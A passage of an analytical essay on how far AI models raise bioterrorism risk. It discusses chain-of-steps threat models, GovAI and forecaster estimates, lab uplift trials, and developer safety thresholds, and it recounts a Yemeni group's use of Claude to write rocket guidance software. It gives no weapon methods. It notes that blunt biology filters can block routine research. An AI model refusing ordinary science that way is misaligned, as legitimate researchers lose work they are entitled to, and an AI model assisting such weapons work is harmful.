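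A case elsewhere in the same report shows how AI can help such people with only part of their problem. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic says the weapons developers it investigated generally already had expertise and access to hardware. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service. Claude had done the work of software engineers, but the first evidence of whether the weapon worked came from a physical test.

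### Attempts that nobody sees

Even with AI companies' reports, the record of attempts is small and incomplete. Bleek counted two known attempts by non-state groups or individuals to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. One was Aum's, and the other used letters sent to news organisations and the US Congress in 2001, which killed five people. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

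Failures are especially easy to miss. The authorities did not notice Aum's first biological attacks. After a later one, neighbours complained about a smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the 1995 subway attack. Without that attack, historians might never have learned that the cult had a biological programme. Other groups may have failed and given up without drawing attention.

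The known cases may be unrepresentative. If most undetected attempts failed early, the known cases make success look more common than it is. But competent groups may also be better at hiding, which would make would-be attackers look less competent than they are.

Official priorities and former members' memories also affect the record. Japanese investigators concentrated on Aum's chemical weapons because those had caused casualties, and researchers did not question key members in detail about the biological programme until years later. Former members of a programme may forget things or have reasons to play down what they achieved.

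AI companies' records have other gaps. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, and its reports include only the cases it detects and chooses to publish. It described the cases in its September report as the most notable, not as typical misuse. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A developer sees even less when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

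### Why the absence of an attack is weak evidence

No public evidence shows that anyone has carried out a biological attack with substantial help from AI. This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't give people the ability to do so, because if hardly anyone tries, there will usually be no attack whether AI helps or not.

Suppose that attempts occur at random, at an average rate of λ per year, and each succeeds with probability p. The chance of seeing no successful attack in T years is

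e^(−λpT)

Take one attempt every two years, so that λ = 0.5, and compare two possibilities. In one, AI is little help and an attempt has a 1% chance of success. In the other, AI is a great help and the chance is 30%. A year without a successful attack has a probability of 99.5% in the first case and 86% in the second. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put about 54% on the first, which is hardly a change. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

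Ten years without an attack would be much stronger evidence. The probability of seeing no attack in that time would be about 95% under the first possibility and 22% under the second, so the same person should then put about 81% on the first. But models have outscored experts on difficult biology tests for less than two years, and someone who began a project with their help might not have finished it yet. Aum worked on biological weapons for several years, and each of the state programmes lasted 12 years or more.

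The absence of an attack also has several possible explanations. People who want to cause harm may prefer simpler weapons, as Philip Egert, another reviewer of *Barriers to Bioweapons*, suggests terrorist groups often do. Safeguards or the police may have stopped some users. An attack could therefore become more likely even if a model's abilities stayed the same, because its safeguards might fail or a group might change its preferences.

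## How threat models can count bottlenecks that knowledge does not remove

Known attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, so analysts have to estimate the risk stage by stage. They list the broad stages a person would have to complete, estimate the chance of completing each one given success in the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities. A benchmark score can inform the estimates for stages that depend on knowledge, but the other stages need separate estimates.

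### Building a garden room

Suppose an amateur wants to build a small room at the end of the garden. The five steps are designing it, choosing the materials, planning the work, getting permission from the town, and doing the carpentry. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the whole project has a 3.1% chance. (All the numbers about garden rooms are invented.)

An AI model then raises the chance of success to 90% for each of the design, the materials and the plan, but it can't saw wood or grant permission. The chance of a finished room rises to 18.2%, 5.8 times the original chance.

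Now suppose that the town hardly ever gives permission, so that step has a 2% chance instead of 50%.

| Chance of permission | Finished room without AI | Finished room with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 18.2% | 5.8 |
| 2% | 0.13% | 0.73% | 5.8 |

The ratio stays the same because the 2% cancels from the numerator and denominator. But the absolute chance of a finished room cannot exceed 2%, even if an assistant makes the other four steps certain.

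Someone who looks only at the ratio will think that AI has transformed amateur building, while someone who looks only at the absolute figures will think it makes hardly any difference. Then the town relaxes its rules, and the chance of permission goes back up to 50%. This adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of a finished room for builders without AI, and more than 17 for builders with it. The AI was already helping before the change, but its help had little effect while permission was so hard to get. An assessment that dismisses uplift because of some other bottleneck is therefore valid only while that bottleneck lasts.

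### Trying again

The builder may also get more than one attempt. If attempts at a step are independent, two attempts raise a 50% chance of success to 75%. Two attempts at every step raise the chance of a finished room from 3.1% to 23.7%, which is a bigger improvement than the AI made. Even at the 2% step, 35 independent applications would have about a 51% chance of at least one success.

But this depends on what the 2% means. The town might hold a lottery in which each application has a 2% chance, or it might allow building on 2% of plots and refuse everyone else, however often they apply. After everyone has applied once, about 2% of residents have permission in either case. After everyone has applied 35 times, about half have permission under the lottery, but still only 2% under the fixed rule. A threat model will therefore overestimate how much repeated attempts help if it represents a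 fixed obstacle as a matter of chance.

Shared causes can also make success more likely than the product of the average success rates for each step. Suppose half of all amateurs are capable people who succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed at each step 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but 29.5% of amateurs finish, almost all of them from the capable half. An analyst who multiplied the five averages would get 3.1%, about a tenth of the true figure.

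Something like this seems to have happened in the laboratory trial with novices. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of the chances for each. This holds only if each chance is conditional on success at the earlier tasks. Multiplying the overall success rates for the DNA task and for virus production (which required success at growing cells) predicts that about four of the 153 participants would complete everything, but nine did. The numbers are small, but plausibly some people were simply better at laboratory work. Multiplying average scores from separate tests could therefore underestimate how many people would finish a project.

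### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain model to ask what kind of person or organisation would most likely be behind a biological attack. They assumed that an actor's power follows a power law, which means that there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. They also assumed that the chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. If N(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) is their chance of success at each of n equally hard steps, then

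expected successes = N(x) × s(x)ⁿ

The number of steps, n, has a large effect because it is an exponent. Suppose 1,000 amateur builders each succeed at a step 30% of the time, and one building firm succeeds 90% of the time. In a project with five steps, we should expect 2.4 finished rooms from the amateurs and 0.6 from the firm. With ten steps, we should expect 0.006 from the amateurs and 0.35 from the firm. Doubling the number of steps therefore takes the amateurs' expected output from four times the firm's to about one-sixtieth of it.

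Sandberg and Nelson reached the same general result. When the chain of steps is long, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. This suggests that AI would shift the risk towards individuals most if it removed whole steps. However, the result follows from the assumed curves and doesn't establish how long the real chain is.

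They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, bases a reply on this point. Montague argues that for the most catastrophic kind of biological threat, one step is vastly harder than all the others because it requires data that people can get only from the outside world. More intelligence could not replace that data, just as no mathematician can find X and Y from the single equation Y = X + 7. Only well-resourced actors could gather the data, so Montague would put more effort into detecting large secret programmes and less into controlling many people's access to biotechnology.

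The logic is sound if the step is as hard as Montague believes, but that belief comes from general reasoning about biology rather than measurements. The argument also applies to new agents with global effects, and is much less reassuring about smaller attacks.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, tries to estimate what a given test result would mean for society. It covers only individuals and groups of up to five people who want to cause an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six inputs to get expected deaths per year and rates the evidence for each input.

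| Input | Evidence | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people with the training and money | High | Direct data and other proxies |
| Chance of success in a laboratory | Low | Experts disagree, though trials may help |
| Chance of success with everything outside the laboratory | Medium | No direct data |
| Share of people who would try | Low | Experts disagree, and governments may have private data |
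| Chance that a release leads to an epidemic | Low | No public estimate |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | High | Many studies of natural epidemics |

Even the last "high" rating relies on indirect evidence, because nobody has data on deliberate epidemics. Apart from the number of people, the four inputs that determine the yearly probability of an epidemic are largely expert judgement. A benchmark can inform the estimate of laboratory success and perhaps one or two others, but not the estimate of how many people would try.

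Righetti then considers a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it raises the share of science and technology graduates who can complete a demanding virology procedure by 10 percentage points. It also enables graduates to write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% intervals, 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after, overlap considerably.

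In this scenario, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members Righetti considers less likely to try than trained biologists.

Righetti assumes that if AI made success much more likely, people without a biology doctorate would be twice as likely to try. That is plausible, but neither test measures it. Using the central estimates, removing this assumption would lower the final probability by about two fifths.

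Righetti's other calculations also show that raising one input alone has a limited effect. If only graduates' laboratory success rises, to 10%, the median estimate stays below 10,000 expected deaths a year. If only their willingness to try rises, to one in a million, the estimate stays below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. An evaluator who studies one input at a time could miss most of the danger, because much of it comes from both inputs rising together.

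Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) reviewed the estimates. Their median probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% in the same scenario. The agreement counts for less because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft first and some of their ranges did not overlap. Uncertainty also grew with each step of the estimate. The reviewers' median high estimate was about ten times their median low estimate for the number of capable people, a hundred times for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousand times for expected deaths.

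Still, stating the inputs lets readers check part of the scenario. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for AI's effect on novices' success rate at the core tasks in Active Site's trial is about −9 to +6 percentage points, which excludes a gain of 10 points. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate, but large enough to make Righetti's scenario unlikely for the models of mid-2025, especially since the trial's tasks were simpler than the scenario's procedure. There is no such result for the models of late 2026.

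### Six kinds of obstacle

Knowledge helps with many obstacles a little, but some would remain for a person who knew everything. They fall roughly into six categories.

| Obstacle | What might weaken it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Money, or paying others for a service | Suppliers can ask questions or refuse |
| Skill | Practice and automation | Somebody has to notice when a result is wrong |
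| Time | Faster planning and machines that work all night | Slow physical processes, and people who give up |
| Teamwork | One person with AI doing several specialists' work | Joining the stages into a whole |
| Secrecy | Fewer people who know about the project | Purchases, premises and services that others can notice |
| Intent | Better odds of success, which might attract people | Most people do not want to cause harm |

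Reducing one of these obstacles can make another worse. Hiring a carpenter makes up for the garden builder's lack of skill, but it costs money and lets someone else know about the project, which is a serious problem for a person with something to hide.

Automation involves a similar exchange. A robot can do work that would otherwise need a steady hand, as it did in the tests of AI agents, but somebody has to own the robot and give the user access to it. The owner may then become the main safeguard. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a 2025 review of the technology, points out that research has until recently centred on trained professionals, who bring safety training and a sense of responsibility for colleagues. Automating a laboratory also removes people who might notice that something is wrong. In a threat model, automation could therefore raise the estimates for both skill and secrecy.

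Past predictions give some reason to doubt that products will quickly replace skill. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, quotes a 2003 article that said the home molecular laboratory was "not far off", and disputes the later claim that commercial kits would let amateurs do dangerous work. Past overconfidence about kits doesn't show that robots and AI will also disappoint, but an analyst should ask for evidence that a tool works for untrained people before raising the estimate for skill.

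Practice is the most common way to ease a bottleneck, and it takes time. Righetti uses past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters to estimate how many would-be attackers would persist. Data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions provide a rough check. Of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. If that is right, an AI model that only helps people who persist for a year would not change the overall success rate much. A model that helps people get past the bottleneck in three months would reach about four times as many.

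Secrecy is harder to quantify because it affects several stages at once. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes, secrecy forced managers to take more of their subordinates' results on trust. Programmes therefore faced poorer technical work as well as the risk of discovery. A threat model that counts secrecy only as a separate "avoiding detection" stage would miss the effect on technical work.

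Analysts' most basic disagreement is about intent. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technological limits, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they had the means. If so, better tools would enable attempts by people who are already motivated. If instead hardly anyone wants to cause this kind of harm, the same tools would lead to few extra attempts. The low number of past attacks fits both explanations, because either a small share of willing people or a small chance of success would keep it low.

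Accidents don't require harmful intent. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026) expects AI to bring more people into advanced biological work, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that lack proper safety systems. Unskilled people may be more likely to have an accident. A threat model designed for terrorism would wrongly count lack of intent and lack of skill as reducing this risk.

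### Novices, trained people, groups and states

A single uplift figure can't describe everyone who might use a model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* separates several kinds of user. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but they still lack expertise and must do the physical work. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, so they can more easily act on information. Insiders have access to a laboratory and can get around checks that would stop an outsider. States already have most of what AI offers and may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement may matter more when it supports a large staff and advanced equipment.

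The review recommends measuring uplift separately for each of these groups. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This fits the red-teaming exercises, where users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

Most published trials have studied novices. Some people in the field think this is the wrong priority, because experts will learn to use a new AI ability long before novices can. An expert may already have the laboratory, colleagues and hands-on skills, and need help with only one missing piece. By the time a novice can finish a whole project with AI, experts may have been getting dangerous help for years. In that case, a policy that waits for novice trials to show uplift would take effect too late.

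The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that people with a science or technology degree and enough money outnumber laboratory biologists with a doctorate by more than a hundred to one. Righetti chose to study non-experts partly because AI could make a bigger difference to people who would almost certainly fail today.

Both arguments can be right at different times. Suppose 10,000 amateurs and 100 professionals try to build garden rooms. Without AI, 0.1% of the amateurs and 20% of the professionals succeed, so the amateurs build 10 rooms and the professionals build 20.

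| AI available | Amateurs who succeed | Extra rooms from amateurs | Professionals who succeed | Extra rooms from professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 0.12% | 2 | 30% | 10 |
| Later model | 1% | 90 | 40% | 20 |

Most of the early model's effect comes from helping professionals, so a trial with amateurs would probably miss it entirely. With the later model, most of the effect comes from amateurs because there are so many more of them. A trial with professionals would therefore give an earlier warning, while a trial with amateurs would be more informative about how large the problem could eventually become. The example assumes that everyone in both groups wants to build a room. If professionals were much less likely to want one, they would account for less of the effect with both models.

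Experts are harder to study, however. METR notes in its post on the laboratory trial that they are difficult to recruit and that researchers would have to define success at new research, which has no established procedure to compare it with. Experts also differ from each other much more than beginners do. Researchers could reduce that problem by comparing each expert's own performance on two similar harmless tasks, one done with AI and one without, in random order.

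### What forecasters expected

Where data are missing, researchers have asked people to estimate the risk directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They were asked to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models could do certain things.

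The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if models had several new capabilities, including the ability to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These specialists evidently thought that such results had some bearing on the real world. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a post about the study, reported that models had already achieved some of the capabilities.

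The fivefold increase cannot be attributed to a test score alone. A forecaster who imagines a world where models match the best virologists may also imagine better robots, cheaper equipment and more people using AI, and the forecast combines all of these. It also describes a package of capabilities, so it does not give the effect of any single benchmark.

Forecasts of very unlikely events are hard to check. If no epidemic happens in 2028, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% will both seem reasonable. Active Site's trial offered a rare chance to test the same kind of judgement against a result that arrived within months. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices without AI and 27% of those with AI to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it.

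The forecasters overestimated both how much AI would help beginners and what beginners could do without it. The second error matters because a risk estimate depends on the baseline as well as the uplift. If fewer people can manage the laboratory work alone, a given risk ratio adds fewer capable people.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters' predictions came closer to the results than those of specialists in biosecurity or virology. Most participants then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. A small change seems right, because the results came from a single trial of models that developers were already replacing.

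The institute also asked what would happen if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Participants thought that this would go with a doubling of the chance of an outbreak. The two figures are compatible. If a quarter of the total risk comes from people like those in the trial, multiplying that quarter by five doubles the total:

0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

The participants may have reasoned differently, but the calculation shows how a large uplift in one group can produce a much smaller overall change.

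After seeing the results and each other's forecasts, participants gave estimates in a notably narrower range. This is probably partly because they updated on shared evidence, as forecasters should, but they may also have moved towards the group, which would not make their estimates more accurate.

### How developers set thresholds

AI developers have to make decisions without waiting for forecasters to agree. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that links certain capabilities to stronger safeguards. The 2025 versions all defined the danger by what people could do with the model rather than by a benchmark score.

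OpenAI rated a model High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and Critical if it could help experts create highly dangerous new ones. The system card for GPT-6.2 still sorts its biology tests by these two levels. Anthropic similarly set a lower threshold for helping people with a basic technical background and a higher one for helping state programmes with moderate resources. Google DeepMind asked whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm in a set of reference scenarios.

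To estimate expected harm, an evaluator needs to consider the whole chain, including how many people would try and what would stop them. Meaningful help is easier to test for, because the evaluator can concentrate on the stages where people use the model. But a model could cross a threshold for meaningful help while a bottleneck at another stage keeps the absolute risk low.

In practice, the companies used similar evidence. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a 2025 summary on the forum LessWrong, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic combined benchmarks, red-teaming and simulated uplift trials. Anthropic has since set warning values for some of its tests in advance, such as the number of fatal errors in a written protocol. But no company has published a formula for turning test results into a probability of harm, and the final step is a judgement.

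That judgement depends heavily on whether danger has to be proved or ruled out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous uplift. If it had required proof of dangerous uplift, the same evidence would have led it to release the model with ordinary safeguards. Benchmarks can now rarely rule out danger, so a developer that applies strong safeguards unless danger is ruled out will probably have to apply them to every leading model until it has another kind of evidence that the model is safe.

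Righetti's scenario suggests a more specific threshold, a gain of 10 percentage points, which a trial can test for. He argues that the scenario's estimated harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The estimate is an average of about 12,000 extra deaths a year, with none in nearly every year and, very rarely, millions. Better tests won't settle whether a framework should treat that average like a predictable yearly loss, because that is a question about values.

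Outsiders also have little control over how companies apply their thresholds. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* notes that developers often decide what independent evaluators may test and are not required to act on the findings. It recommends independent testing of any model that the US government buys or uses.

### Acting before there is proof

Waiting for proof of end-to-end success would mean waiting for an attack or for a trial that nobody can ethically run. Safeguards also take time to build. METR's post distinguishes the date when a developer should start work on safeguards from the date when they have to be reliable, and argues that work should start well before any trial shows a need. Using safeguards early also lets developers find out which legitimate scientists their filters are blocking.

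A simple rule captures much of the argument. Let q be the chance that a model adds real danger, H the harm that a safeguard would prevent if it does, and C the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if

q × H > C

If H is a thousand times C, the decision requires a q of only slightly more than 0.1%, far below the almost 100% that proof would give.

Developers have reason to act early even when a strong bottleneck means a model's help makes little difference. The bottleneck may weaken later, making that help important, and developers can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Defenders can also add protection outside the AI model, because halving the chance of success at any one stage halves the chance of finishing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, specialists who considered safeguards on models together with mandatory checks on orders of synthetic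 DNA lowered their risk estimates almost to the original level. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that many participants in its discussions on AI and biology thought meaningful risk reduction was possible now, although they found uplift and baselines hard to measure.

The rule's weakness is that anybody can justify almost any precaution by making H large enough, so much depends on an honest estimate of q. A benchmark score does not provide that estimate, because it covers only some of the stages. The one large laboratory trial also found much less uplift than specialists had expected, even though benchmark scores were already above the expert baseline.

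Treating benchmark scores as a measure of risk also causes practical problems. LatchBio's tests of refusals showed that filters triggered by biological subjects in general can block routine research. And if every new model prompts the same warning, people will stop learning anything from it.

Epoch AI considers the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, partly because its designers set out to test practical laboratory know-how. A rise on such a test is a good reason to raise the estimate for the stages it covers, begin a laboratory trial and check that safeguards work. It doesn't justify raising the estimates for means, secrecy or intent, which need separate evidence from suppliers, police and intelligence agencies. Little of that evidence is public.
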